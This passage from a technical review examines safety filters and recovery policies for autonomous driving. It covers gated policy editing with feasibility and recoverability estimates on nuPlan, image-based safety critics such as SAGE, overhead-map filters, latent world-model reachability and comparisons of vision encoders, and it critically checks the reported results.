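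Freezing the original weights did not protect the old skills. The added modules made up only 0.6 per cent of Diffusion Planner's weights, but they were active in every state, and the planner lost more than half of its passes. Much of that loss depended on the order of training. When the groups were trained in reverse order, the same method ended with a driving score of 0.78, compared with 0.32 in the original order and 0.82 before any update. Replaying old examples prevented nearly all of Diffusion Planner's losses, but the planner gained only two passes. Li, Mao and colleagues found that no update in their main set of 24 runs measurably improved on the original planner when the updated planner controlled the car. All these updates trained the planner to imitate human driving and did not target its own failures.

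Reinforcement learning can do similar damage. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model did best after two rounds of reinforcement learning in a simulator, and further rounds cut its success rate from 55 to 45 per cent. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that retraining all of a planner's weights gave a near-perfect collision score of 0.99, but the car became overly cautious and made less progress.

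Mixing old and new data is gentler, though the gain can be small. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) added generated dangerous scenarios to a replay of Diffusion Planner's training data. The failure rate on dangerous test scenarios fell from 36.8 to 34.0 per cent.

### Which states a policy can be brought back from

Suppose that the car from the earlier examples has a task policy that never brakes harder than 4 m/s², although the car can brake at up to 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the policy needs 50 metres to stop behind the lorry. If the gap is 45 metres, the car is outside the policy's feasible set and will crash if the policy keeps control. About a quarter of a second of full braking slows the car to 17.9 m/s and leaves a gap of 40 metres, which is just enough for the policy to stop the car with its own gentler braking.

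| Gap at 20 m/s | What the original policy does | Full braking needed before it can take over again |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Stops 10 m short | None |
| 45 m | Crashes | 0.26 s |
| 30 m | Crashes | 1.38 s |
| 20 m | Crashes | No amount is enough |

The first state is feasible, the next two are recoverable, and the last is neither. A filter that waited until the last safe moment would let the policy brake gently from 45 metres for 2.8 seconds, then have to brake fully until the car stopped. Editing acts earlier and more briefly, but it requires an accurate estimate of what this particular policy can handle.

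In the braking example, every state from which the car can avoid a crash is either feasible or recoverable. Guan and Li use a two-dimensional motorway scenario, with a slip road and a construction zone on the main road, to show that this is not always true. The car's forward speed is constant, and the controller sets only its sideways speed. The original policy steers the car back towards the centreline of the main road when the car is near it, but further away everywhere else. The policy's feasible set is therefore a region around the centreline.

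A better driver could stay safe from a larger region, including parts of the slip road. From some states on the slip road, no manoeuvre brings the car safely into the region around the centreline. A driver who can follow the slip road is safe in these states, but the original policy is not. A temporary correction can't save it because the correction could never safely hand back control. Once training is complete, the method does not intervene in these states, so it would let the car crash where an ordinary recovery policy could have kept it safe.

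### The two indicators

The feasibility indicator F(x) is 1 if the original policy keeps the car safe for ever from state x, and 0 if it does not. It satisfies

F(x) = 0 if x is in the failure set; otherwise F(x) = F(x′)

where x′ is the state that follows when the original policy chooses the action. The calculation starts with F = 1 in every state outside the failure set and applies this rule repeatedly. The first update removes states from which the policy fails in one step, the second removes those from which it fails in two, and so on. With ten steps a second, the car 45 metres from the lorry hits it after 3.4 seconds of gentle braking, so that state drops out at the 35th update. The starting point matters because F = 0 everywhere also satisfies the rule.

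The recoverability indicator G(x) measures how quickly the best correction can bring the car back into the feasible set:

- G(x) = 1 if x is in the feasible set
- G(x) = 0 if x is in the failure set
- G(x) = β · max over u of G(x′) in every other state

The discount β lies between 0 and 1, and x′ is now the state that follows the best action u. This is the recovery Bellman operator, which solves a reach-avoid problem with the original policy's feasible set as the target. If the fastest safe return takes n steps, G equals βⁿ. With β = 0.99 and ten steps a second, G is 0.97 at a gap of 45 metres, 0.87 at 30 metres and 0 at 20 metres.

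The discount makes the update a contraction, as in the discounted safety equation. In that equation, the discount could also make a doomed state look safe. That error does not occur here, because G is positive for every recoverable state, however far it is from the feasible set, and exactly zero for every unrecoverable one. But a neural network will rarely output exactly zero, so the working system needs a threshold.

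### The correction and how it is trained

The edited policy is

π_edited(x) = π(x) + g(x) · δ(x)

where π is the original policy, δ is a trained correction and g is a gate that is either 0 or 1. While the gate is closed, the output is identical to the original policy's. This is the main difference from the added modules that Li, Mao and colleagues tested, which changed the output all the time.

In the nuPlan experiments, the original policy outputs a planned trajectory. The correction shifts that trajectory forwards or backwards and sideways at points 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds ahead, and fades to zero before 3 seconds. A separate controller then steers the car along the corrected trajectory, aiming at the point one second ahead.

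Guan and Li train the parts in this order:

1. Let the original policy drive complete simulated runs. If a run contains no collision and the car never leaves the drivable area, label all its states 1. Otherwise label every state up to the first failure 0.
2. Train a network to predict these labels. This network is F.
3. Copy F's weights into a second network, G, as a starting point.
4. Let the car drive with the correction switched on, from states where F is below 0.3, until it fails or F rises above 0.9. Give a reward of 1 for a successful return and nothing otherwise.
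5. Adjust G towards the discounted reward that followed each state.
6. Adjust the correction so that actions become more likely if they turned out better than G predicted. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far one update can change the policy.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6. The original network's weights never change.

The alternation is necessary because the recoverable set and the correction depend on each other. Early in training, the correction can rescue the car only from states close to the feasible set, so G is high only there. As the correction improves, the region where G is high expands. The correction therefore has to act during training in every safe state outside the feasible set, including states that may turn out to be unrecoverable.

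### When the gate opens and closes

On the road, the gate opens when F is below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1. It closes when F rises above 0.9. Otherwise, it stays as it is.

F is now a network's estimate between 0 and 1 and fluctuates from step to step, but the gap between its two thresholds prevents the chattering described in the previous section. With the higher closing threshold, the original policy also regains control only when the network predicts with high confidence that this policy can cope.

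In practice, the threshold for G screens out states from which the network predicts that most recovery attempts will fail. It has little to do with how long a recovery takes. With a discount of 0.99, an exact G would fall below 0.1 only if the recovery took about 230 steps, or 23 seconds at ten steps a second, and a nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds according to *CaRL* (2025).

If F is low and G is below 0.1, a closed gate stays closed and the original policy continues towards the crash. The training reward is also no higher for a slower impact. An engineer using this method should add a separate rule, such as full braking, for these states.

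### The red-light case

Guan and Li examine in detail one hazardous scenario that they kept out of the training data. The car approaches a red light at 7.7 m/s. Another vehicle comes from the side, stops to let the car pass, and starts moving again at 11.3 seconds. The original policy slows for the light, brakes harder when the other vehicle moves, and collides with it at 14.1 seconds. F first falls below 0.3 at 9.0 seconds, 5.1 seconds before the crash.

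The edited policy intervenes three times, from 9.0 to 9.9 seconds, from 11.4 to 12.3 and from 12.9 to 13.2. The corrections make the car faster and shift it to the left, and it passes in front of the other vehicle at up to 8.2 m/s. To find out which interventions mattered, Guan and Li removed each one in turn and kept the timing of the other two:

| Interventions | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Collision |
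| All three | Car passes, smallest gap 0.53 m |
| Second and third only | Collision |
| First and third only | Collision |
| First and second only | Car passes, smallest gap 0.45 m |

So 2.1 seconds of correction turned a crash into a narrow pass. The fixed timing limits what the test shows, because a working gate might have opened at other times to make up for a missing intervention.

The manoeuvre is questionable because the car was slowing for a red light and the correction made it speed up. Guan and Li don't say whether the light had changed before the car crossed. Their definition of failure covers only collisions and leaving the drivable area, so training does not penalise the correction for running a red light. nuPlan's overall driving score would not reveal the problem either, because the closed-loop measures that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) list for the benchmark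 in *Towards learning-based planning* don't include obeying traffic lights.

### Results on 1,708 scenarios

The main test covers 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, including many rare and hazardous ones. The original policy failed in 244 and stayed safe in 1,464. For comparison, Guan and Li used conventional reinforcement learning to retrain all of the original policy's weights on the same training data.

| | Original policy | Edited policy | Retrained policy |
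|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired, out of 244 | – | 117 (48.0%) | 111 (45.5%) |
| Safe scenarios kept safe, out of 1,464 | – | 1,451 (99.1%) | 871 (59.5%) |
| Total unsafe scenarios afterwards | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The 48 per cent reduction that Guan and Li report covers only the 244 scenarios in which the original policy failed. The edited policy still failed in 127 of these, and it also failed in 13 scenarios that the original handled safely. Total failures therefore fell from 244 to 140, a reduction of about 43 per cent.

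Editing and retraining repaired almost the same number of scenarios, and the difference of six is too small to show that editing is better at repair. Editing did preserve more of the original policy's performance. The retrained policy failed in 593 scenarios that had been safe, and ended with three times as many failures as the original. On the originally safe scenarios, the edited policy's average driving scores all stayed within half a point of the original's, out of 100, while the retrained policy scored higher on efficiency but considerably worse on risk, comfort and compliance.

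However, retraining every weight only on failure scenarios is the form of retraining most likely to destroy old skills. *AXE* (2026) describes a more careful form of reinforcement learning that freezes a driving network of 48.3 million weights, trains 0.54 million added ones, and penalises the new policy for moving away from the old one. Guan and Li did not test such a method, or one that replays ordinary driving, so the size of their method's advantage over good retraining is unknown.

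The gate opened in 85 (5.8 per cent) of the originally safe scenarios. These interventions were unnecessary because the original policy would have finished the run safely. A closed gate leaves the original behaviour unchanged, so if the simulation repeats exactly, all 13 new failures must have come from these 85 scenarios. About one in seven of these scenarios therefore ended in a failure.

This matters for ordinary driving, where the original policy fails far less often than in a test set full of hazards. At the same rates of repair and damage, editing would cause more failures than it prevented if the original policy failed in fewer than about 1.8 per cent of scenarios. The gate would probably open less often in easy traffic, which would lower that figure, but only a test on ordinary driving could show by how much.

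The red-light scenario was separate from the training data, but Guan and Li also don't state whether all 1,708 scenarios were. If some were not, the repair rate could be too high.

### What the theorem promises and what happened

Guan and Li prove that the edited policy keeps the car safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state. The gate opens at once, the correction returns the car to the feasible set before any failure, and the original policy then keeps it safe until the next disturbance. Most of this follows from the definitions, since a recoverable state is one from which a safe return exists. The harder part is proving that the alternating procedure finds all such states and the fastest return from each.

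The proof assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, that F and G are exact, and that the correction can choose the best action in every state. The working system instead uses learned estimates of F and G and a learned correction. The definition of F also requires the car to stay safe forever, but the labels come from runs of limited length. A state one second before the end of a run is labelled 1 if the car survives that second, even if it would have crashed just afterwards.

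Because of these differences, the edited policy failed in 13 scenarios that had been safe before. With exact sets, these failures could not have happened, since the gate would have stayed closed unless a safe return was available.

The 127 scenarios that the edited policy did not repair are harder to interpret. The gate opened in 202 of the 244 unsafe scenarios (82.8 per cent) and stayed closed in 42. In those 42, the system either failed to detect the danger or classified the car as unrecoverable, which may have been correct in some cases. In the other 85 failures, G was at least 0.1 at some point, so the system classified the car as recoverable but failed to save it. Including the 13 new failures, the car crashed or left the road after being classified as recoverable in 98 of the 140 failures. A later event may have made some of these states unrecoverable, but the theorem does not show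 how many.

In the red-light case, one estimate was clearly wrong. F rose above 0.9 at 9.9 seconds, and the gate closed on the assumption that the original policy could keep the car safe from there, but without the second intervention the car crashed. The network may have had no way to foresee that the other vehicle would move at 11.3 seconds. If so, the same visible situation could have led to either outcome, which violates the first assumption of the proof. In such traffic F can at best be a probability, and a threshold of 0.9 leaves some risk each time the gate closes.

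The theorem therefore describes the goal of the training, but it gives no guarantee for the networks that Guan and Li tested.

### What the policy receives, and whether other cars react

Guan and Li don't name the policy they repaired. They say only that F takes the original model's feature encoding, the internal numbers that the model computes from its own input. Given nuPlan's design, the model's own input was very likely a list of tracked objects and a map. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) explain in *nuPlan* that the simulator does not redraw camera images when the car leaves its recorded path, so a planner that controls the car works from labelled positions of other road users.

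These labels are better than those a car would have on the road, because Karnchanachari and colleagues produced them with software that can use later sensor readings as well as earlier ones. When they added noise to the labels, the score of one learned planner fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. But an average score is weak evidence of how noise would affect F and G, where a small error near a threshold can open the gate or keep it shut.

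Whether the other cars react affects the results more directly. In nuPlan's non-reactive mode, they follow their recorded paths whatever the simulated car does. Guan and Li used such a replay for the red-light case. In the recording, the other driver set off in response to a human-driven car, and the replayed vehicle sets off at the same moment even if the simulated car is in its way. A real driver might have waited, so the original policy's crash may be partly an artefact of the replay. The successful pass may also depend on the replay, since a real driver could have reacted to the simulated car's acceleration.

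Guan and Li don't specify the traffic mode for the full set of 1,708 scenarios. If it was also replay, some of the 244 original failures could be collisions that attentive drivers would have prevented, and the correction may have learned to avoid cars that don't react to it. Caesar and colleagues report that such collisions account for most interventions in non-reactive simulation.

Switching to nuPlan's standard reactive traffic would only partly solve this. Its cars adjust their speed to whatever is ahead in their lane, but pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared traffic models in a set of hard scenarios with Diffusion Planner driving. The collision rate for the planner's car was 1.5 per cent with replayed traffic, 2.3 per cent with the standard reactive cars and 1.5 per cent with cars that used behaviour learned from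 recordings. The standard cars reacted too late at junctions because they respond only to the vehicle in front.

Diffusion Planner's overall score also depends on the traffic: *CaRL* reports 90 with replayed traffic and 83 with reactive cars. F learns from runs in one kind of traffic, so changing the traffic can move the boundary of the feasible set. Before relying on an edited policy, an engineer would have to collect new labels for F in traffic that reacts realistically, retrain G and the correction against them, and recount the repaired and newly broken scenarios.

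## Learning recovery from camera images

The policy that Guan and Li repaired very likely received a list of tracked objects and a map. Nearly every other recovery policy described so far also works from ready-made measurements, such as the gap to an obstacle or the distance to the road edge. A camera supplies only pixel values, so a recovery policy that uses one has to work out from the image how close the car is to failure, or rely on another program to interpret the image first.

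### Why images are hard for reachability analysis

Reachability analysis needs the dynamics f, which predict how the state changes under each action. For a car's position and speed, f follows from mechanics. Nobody has such an equation for pixels, because each pixel's next colour depends on all the objects in view, their surfaces and the lighting. Without f, an engineer can neither run a grid solver nor compute the safest control from ∇V · f.

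Images also have far too many variables for a grid. Chen and colleagues use images of 192 by 144 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 82,944 numbers. A grid with only two points per axis would need 2^82,944 points. But almost all of these combinations are noise that no camera on a road would record. Real road images differ in relatively few ways, such as where the road goes and how the car is positioned on it, so a network can compress them to a few dozen or a few hundred numbers.

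A single picture may also leave out part of the state. In the braking example, a car 30 metres behind the lorry has a safety value of +5 at 20 m/s and −9 at 25 m/s, yet the camera records the same picture at both speeds. A critic trained equally on both cases, with only the picture as input, would learn the average, −2, and wrongly classify the slower car as unable to stop in time. Adding the speedometer reading as an input solves this. Grip is harder to supply because no ordinary instrument measures it directly and ice can look like wet tarmac.

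### Distances that only the training program needs

The training target for a safety critic contains the margin l(x), but the critic does not need the margin as an input. During training, a simulator can therefore supply the true distance to the road edge for the target, while the critic receives only the image and the speed. After training, the car does not need to measure this distance, because the critic has learned to estimate from the image and speed how small the margin will become.

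This differs from estimating the car's current distance from the road's edge. A car one metre from the edge and parallel to it may be safer than a car in the middle of the road that is heading fast towards the edge. Chen and colleagues note that the two situations are easy to tell apart from the car's position and heading but look much more alike from the driver's seat.

A simulator can supply the distances needed for training. With recordings from real roads, engineers have to measure the distances with other sensors or label the images. However, simulated images differ from real ones, and a policy trained only on simulated images may misinterpret images of real roads.

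### Learning the value from an image embedding

The most direct approach compresses each image to a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and trains the safety critic on that list. Chen and colleagues did this in 2021 with SAGE (Safe Autonomous racinG on Ego-vision), a racing system. They described their task as the highest-dimensional problem to which anyone had applied this kind of reachability analysis at the time.

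They first let a simulated car drive at random and collected its camera images. They then trained a variational autoencoder on these images, a network that compresses each image into an embedding and reconstructs the image from it. They trained it further to reconstruct the outlines of the road boundaries, so that the embedding would keep the shape of the road. The embedding has 32 numbers, and a small network adds eight more that encode the car's speed.

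Two separate pairs of networks use these 40 numbers. The task policy and its critic learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for driving fast and a penalty for leaving the track. The recovery policy and the safety critic learn from the discounted safety equation. The switch described earlier, with threshold ε, connects the two pairs. All four networks start from random weights.

Chen and colleagues tested SAGE in Learn-to-Race, a racing simulator, on a model of the 3.8-kilometre Thruxton Circuit in England. A run ends when the car completes a lap, leaves the track, hits something or stops making progress. The simulator keeps running while the controller computes, so a slow network controls the car using old information.

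For comparison, they built a fixed safety filter from the kinematic bicycle model. They used a grid solver to compute its safety value from the car's position, speed and heading, one section of track at a time. This filter received the car's true position and heading, which SAGE did not. The table shows the average share of a lap that each driver completed:

| Driver | Threshold ε | Lap completed | Average speed |
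|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | 0.5% | 12 km/h |
| Random actions, fixed filter | 3.0 m | 36% | 8 km/h |
| Random actions, fixed filter | 4.2 m | 64% | 12 km/h |
| Learned task policy alone | – | 62% | 48 km/h |
| Learned task policy, fixed filter | 3.0 m | 26% | 50 km/h |
| Learned task policy, fixed filter | 4.2 m | 49% | 34 km/h |
| SAGE | 3.0 m | 80% | 53 km/h |
| Predictive controller, no learning | – | 100% | 45 km/h |

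The fixed filter helped most at the start of training. With it, the untrained task policy completed nearly 80 per cent of a lap, compared with little more than 5 per cent without it. However, whenever the safety value fell too low, the filter braked as hard as possible and steered towards the centreline, and the car averaged less than 10 km/h. As the task policy learned to drive faster, it completed less of the lap with the filter, because braking and steering this way at higher speeds made the car lose traction and spin.

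That failure occurs because the kinematic model lets a car brake and steer at full strength at the same time. SAGE's recovery policy learned from what happened in the detailed simulator, and Chen and colleagues report that it recovered more smoothly, without the hard braking or the spins.

Chen and colleagues chose the fixed filter's threshold of 4.2 metres after trying a range of values with the random driver. (They write that this driver completed over 80 per cent of a lap at 4.2 metres, but the figure in their table is 64 per cent.) SAGE's threshold of 3.0 metres is the length of the car, a rough allowance for treating the car as a point at its rear axle in the safety calculation. To check that SAGE's advantage did not come from its smaller threshold, they also ran the fixed filter at 3.0 metres, where it did much worse.

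The comparison with the unfiltered task policy is less conclusive. SAGE completed 80 per cent of a lap and the task policy alone completed 62 per cent, but these results came from five random seeds and varied by 23 and 39 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. One of SAGE's figures also looks wrong, because 80 per cent of the lap would take about 205 seconds at 53 km/h, but the same table lists an average run length of 59 seconds.

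Training and testing also used the same track, so the experiment does not show that the embedding would work on an unfamiliar road. A predictive controller without any learning finished every lap at 45 km/h. SAGE shows that a network can learn a useful safety value from images, but its driving was far from reliable.

### Converting the scene to an overhead map

A different approach separates perception from estimating danger. One program produces a top-down map of the surroundings, which the safety critic takes as input. Feng and colleagues tested this on small racing cars, using the gradient-free training method described earlier.

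Feng and colleagues use a black-and-white map of 128 by 128 pixels, centred on the car and rotated with it, in which each pixel shows whether that spot is free or blocked. The network also receives a number that sets how strong a disturbance to expect, and the car's speed, yaw rate, slip angle and steering angle, so it does not have to infer the car's motion from the map. They chose a map over laser-scanner distances because the scanner cannot see around a sharp corner.

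Feng and colleagues widen the area the map covers as the car speeds up, because a faster car needs to see further ahead. With a 20-metre map, each pixel is about 16 centimetres wide, but a car at 10 m/s sees at most two seconds ahead. A 40-metre map shows twice as far at half the resolution.

There is still no equation for how the pixels change, but training does not require one. The simulator moves the car according to a vehicle model with sideways slip, then draws a new map from the new position. A learned adversary pushes the car sideways and weakens its steering and acceleration. For example, when the disturbance number is 0.1 and the car is moving at 9 m/s, the adversary can push it sideways at up to 1 m/s.

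The car uses the gradual kind of filter described earlier. The filter predicts the next state for each of a batch of possible actions, and if none of them keeps the safety value high enough, the recovery policy takes over. The car therefore needs both a vehicle model and the network while it drives.

Feng and colleagues trained on 20 simulated tracks and tested on these and on three others. The task policy was a deliberately poorly tuned planner, and each trial lasted 40 seconds:

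| Tracks | Trials with a collision, no filter | Trials with a collision, filter | Average speed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 56% | 0% | 9.25 m/s |
| New | 48% | 0% | 9.17 m/s |

The speeds are close to the car's maximum of 10 m/s, so the filter did not prevent collisions simply by slowing the car down. The results cover 50 trials. If that means 50 on each set of tracks, the true collision rate with the filter could be as high as about 6 per cent. The result on new tracks is still better evidence than SAGE's, because the network had not seen those layouts.

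They then moved the system to a physical model car. After further training on smaller simulated tracks, the car drove ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, at an average of 1.07 m/s. Without the filter, the planner hit the boundary three times in the first lap.

The physical test used no onboard camera. The car first drove a slow lap to map the track. A motion-capture system in the room then tracked the car's position, because its own laser scanner failed to do so at higher speeds. A laptop drew each overhead map from the track layout and the car's position. The test therefore shows that the safety network tolerates a real car's steering errors and a delay of about 50 milliseconds, but not that it tolerates mistakes in a map drawn from camera images.

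The test also provides little evidence about skidding, because the car could not exceed 1.5 m/s and Feng and colleagues set their vehicle model to ignore sideways slip below that speed. A road car at 20 m/s would travel a metre during the same 50-millisecond delay, compared with at most 7.5 centimetres in this test.

### Learning inside a world model

Both SAGE and the map-based system learned by driving in a simulator. If no simulator reproduces the danger well enough, an engineer can train a world model on recorded images and actions and use it as the simulator. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, showed how to learn a recovery policy this way. They trained it as follows:

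1. Collect recordings of images and actions, including some that end in failure.
2. Train the world model. Its encoder compresses each image, together with what the model remembers from earlier images, to a latent state z. Its transition model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and the action.
3. Label the images that show a failure, and train a classifier l(z) to give a negative number for these and a positive number for the rest.
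4. Encode a randomly chosen recorded image as a starting point. Let the recovery policy choose actions and the world model predict what follows.
5. Train the safety critic and the recovery policy on these imagined sequences.

The training target comes from the discounted safety equation, with latent states in place of the car's state. If the world model predicts several possible next states, the equation uses the average of their values.

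Starting from recorded images matters because a random list of latent numbers would probably not correspond to any real scene. In their test with a simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues stopped each imagined sequence after 25 steps, because small prediction errors accumulate and the predictions drift away from the training data. The critic can still learn about failures more than 25 steps ahead, because each target includes the estimated value of the next state.

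Averaging over predicted states can hide a rare bad outcome, as in the earlier gust example. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using the worst of several sampled predictions instead, which would make the policy more cautious.

While the car drives, the filter encodes the current image, predicts the next latent state under the proposed action, and hands control to the recovery policy if the value of that state is too low. It does this without a vehicle model or a measured distance.

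Nakamura and colleagues ran their car test in a simple simulation of a Dubins' car, which moves at a constant 1 m/s and has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. They trained the world model on 2,000 recordings of random steering. Because this car has only three state variables, they could compute the exact safe set on a grid and compare it with two learned critics. One critic received the images and the car's heading, and the other received the car's true position and heading.

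| | Critic with images | Critic with true state |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classed as safe | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Safe states classed as unsafe | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Starts from which the recovery policy stayed safe, out of 250 | 240 | 246 |

The exact controller avoids the obstacle from all 250 starting states. The recovery policy failed six more times when it worked from images, a small increase. But the test was easy to handle from images because the speed was constant, the heading was supplied as a separate input, and the scene contained no visual distractions.

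Nakamura and colleagues also trained a world model on recordings in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting critic classed states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape, which made the filter too cautious. Leaving failures out of the training data is more dangerous, because a world model trained without examples of skids cannot predict them. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter protects only against outcomes that the model can predict. The training data for a road car would therefore have to include recorded or simulated skids and near-crashes.

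Their other tests used robot arms. In simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The classifier recognised the failure only once the blocks had fallen, 28 steps into one sequence, but the safety value turned negative at step 14, when they began to wobble. Over 50 runs, the results were:

| Filter | Blocks knocked over | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|
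| None | 18 runs | 32 runs |
| Cost critic, looser threshold | 14 runs | 34 runs |
| Cost critic, stricter threshold | 11 runs | 4 runs |
| Latent safety value | 10 runs | 40 runs |

The cost critic used the same world model and failure classifier, so this comparison isolates the learning rule better than most comparisons do. With a strict threshold, the critic prevented almost as many failures as the safety value, but the robot then finished almost no tasks.

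When a physical arm had to lift an open bag of sweets, the filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 runs to 4 of 15, and three of those four spilled a single sweet. The filter also worked with bags of other colours, but it failed with two bags of a different brand, which were stiffer and held sweets of a different weight. The encoder still recognised these as bags, but the transition model had learned how the original bags moved. A driving system could have a similar problem on a road that looks familiar but has different grip.

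### How an image becomes a failure label

For the sweets, Nakamura and colleagues labelled the images by hand, and for the simulated car a program labelled them from the true position. They suggest that a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, might take over the manual work. The classifier then trains on

loss = average over safe images of max{0, δ − l(z)} + average over failure images of max{0, δ + l(z)}

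where δ is a positive constant. With δ = 1, a safe image with an output of 0.3 adds 0.7 to the loss, and one with an output of 1.2 adds nothing. A failure image with an output of 0.3 adds 1.3, so the classifier learns to push the two groups apart.

This allows the system to learn failures that can't be expressed as a distance, such as spilled sweets. For driving, these could include a wheel on soft ground or a load that has shifted. But once the output for a safe image is above δ, raising it further doesn't reduce the loss, so a car two metres from an obstacle and a car fifty metres from it may get the same score. The safety value then has no physical unit, and neither do the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 in Nakamura and colleagues' filters.

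Flat scores also limit how far ahead the discounted value can see. Suppose the classifier gives exactly +1 to every safe image and −1 to every failure. For a car that is certain to fail in n steps, the discounted value is

V = 1 − 2γⁿ

With γ = 0.99, this is negative only if the failure is at most 68 steps away. At ten steps a second, that is 6.8 seconds, which is enough time to stop from 20 m/s on a dry road (2.5 seconds) but not on ice (10 seconds). An engineer can raise γ or the threshold ε to detect failures further ahead, or train with true distances where they exist.

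A classifier also fixes the definition of failure before training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose it later by providing an example image. The filter measures how similar the current latent state is to that image and treats states above a similarity threshold as failures. During training, any recorded image can serve as the failure example, so the filter learns to steer away from whatever image it receives.

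The similarity measure gives a graded signal, unlike a plain classifier, but it needs a cut-off. Agrawal and colleagues set it from pairs of images that a user has labelled as similar or not, so that a chosen share of the similar pairs, say 95 per cent, counts as failures. This guarantee applies to the similarity measure, and they use the same cut-off for the safety value by assuming that the critic's errors are small. In experiments with a simulated Dubins' car and a robot arm that sweeps objects across a table, they report that the adaptable filter performs about as well as one trained for a single failure.

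### Choosing a vision encoder

Training an encoder from scratch takes many images, but an engineer can instead start from one already trained on a large collection of pictures. Tabbara and colleagues compared four such networks in 2025: VC-1, trained on robot and natural images; R3M, trained on first-person video; DINOv2, trained on a large set of unlabelled images; and ResNet-50, trained to name objects. For DINOv2, they used either its single summary of the whole image or its separate descriptions of all the patches.

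An engineer can freeze an encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, or fine-tune it by continuing to train it together with the safety critic. The table shows some results for two simulated vehicles over 50 runs each. One was a Dubins' car seen from above, and the other, CarGoal, was a small robot car that had to reach a goal using its own camera. Violations are the average number of steps per run that the vehicle spent in a failure state.

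| Encoder | Dubins' car: violations | CarGoal: violations | CarGoal: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8.2 | 61 | 100% |
| DINOv2 summary, frozen | 5.0 | 49 | 44% |
| DINOv2 summary, fine-tuned | 0.6 | 31 | 26% |
| VC-1, frozen | 8.9 | 53 | 38% |
| VC-1, fine-tuned | 7.3 | 19 | 24% |
| R3M, frozen | 8.4 | 73 | 86% |
| R3M, fine-tuned | 7.9 | 49 | 32% |
| Trained from scratch | 6.0 | 36 | 28% |

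Some filters with frozen encoders did worse than no filter. An encoder trained to describe pictures in general may discard the details that show how close an obstacle is. Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons, which also included a simulated humanoid robot that had to put an apple in a bowl. The fine-tuned DINOv2 summary was the most consistent, with the fewest violations among the fine-tuned encoders for the Dubins' car and the humanoid, and the third fewest in CarGoal.

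In CarGoal, the filter with the fewest violations made the car safer but cut the share of runs in which it reached its goal from 100 per cent without a filter to 24 per cent. Even with this filter, the car spent 19 steps per run in a failure state. An engineer who compared filters only by violations would choose this one, despite how rarely the car reaches its goal.

Fine-tuning also changes the latent state, so a world model trained on the old latent state no longer works, and the filter has to judge actions with the critic alone. Tabbara and colleagues found that fine-tuning the encoder and relying on the critic was still usually better than keeping the encoder frozen and using the world model to predict the next state. The exception was DINOv2 with all its patches, whose world model predicted well. For the humanoid, this frozen encoder had 1.9 violations per run when the filter used the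 prediction and 3.5 when it used the critic alone. R3M, whose predictions were poor, had 8.1 violations with the prediction and 1.9 with the critic alone.

A good failure classifier did not guarantee a good filter either. DINOv2 with all its patches gave some of the best classifiers, but its fine-tuned filters never had the fewest violations. Recognising that a collision has happened is easier than recognising that one has become unavoidable, so engineers have to test the complete filter during driving.

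The only test with realistic cars was in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, where one car followed another and the camera looked through the windscreen. Tabbara and colleagues tested failure classifiers in CARLA but did not report running a filter there. The correlation between the classifier's output and the true failures was 0.60 with the fine-tuned DINOv2 summary and 0.24 with the frozen version. In CarGoal, the fine-tuned version reached 0.90. The filter results for vision encoders therefore come from toy vehicles and a humanoid robot, and they don't establish which encoder would be best for a road car.

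### What speaks for each approach

The overhead map needs the least data, because a program can draw any number of maps from a vehicle model and a set of track layouts. The safety network never trains on camera images, so the simulator's images don't have to look real. But the road car then needs a perception system that produces equally good maps from its cameras, and someone has to collect data to train it. SAGE needed camera images paired with distances, and used 250,000 steps of simulated driving on a single track. The world model needs no vehicle model and can learn from a modest set of recordings (1,300 in the sweets example) if they include failures.

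The map-based filter also trained faster. Feng and colleagues trained their racing filter in about an hour, while Tabbara and colleagues needed one to two days for each world model and another one to two days for the safety critic. These times are only a rough guide because the systems solved different problems on different hardware. In use, Tabbara and colleagues' filters took 9 to 19 milliseconds per decision, including the time to encode the image and predict the next latent state. At 20 m/s, a car travels at most 39 centimetres in that time. The 50 milliseconds in the physical racing test also included a wireless link, but no time for turning camera images into a map.

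The map is easiest to check because, if the car fails, an engineer can compare it with the real scene. If the map was wrong, the fault lies in the perception system; otherwise it lies in the safety value or the vehicle model. With an embedding, the fault is harder to locate. An engineer can reconstruct the picture from SAGE's 32 numbers to see whether an obstacle has disappeared, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that the critic uses the obstacle correctly. Tabbara and colleagues covered one patch of the image at a time and recorded how the safety value changed, which shows whether the critic responds to the obstacle or to the background. With a world model, an engineer can also compare predicted images with what the camera later recorded.

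The overhead map is the best starting point for a car that already builds a reliable map of its surroundings. It has the best results at speed and on new tracks, although only with small racing cars and without a camera. A world model is worth the extra work if the failure is visible in an image but hard to define as a distance, or if no simulator reproduces it. An embedding like SAGE's is the simplest to put in a car because it needs neither a map nor a prediction of the next state. However, its results on the road it trained on give little reason to prefer it when either of the others is available.

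## What cameras miss, and falling back when they mislead

A recovery policy that works from camera images can fail for two reasons. First, the images, or the latent state computed from them, may lack information needed for safety, such as whether the road is icy. A better sensor or encoder can supply that information. Second, the images may contain everything necessary, but the task policy misinterprets them and, for example, follows the wrong line off the road. This problem requires a way to detect the misinterpretation and a fallback that still works when the camera's evidence is wrong.

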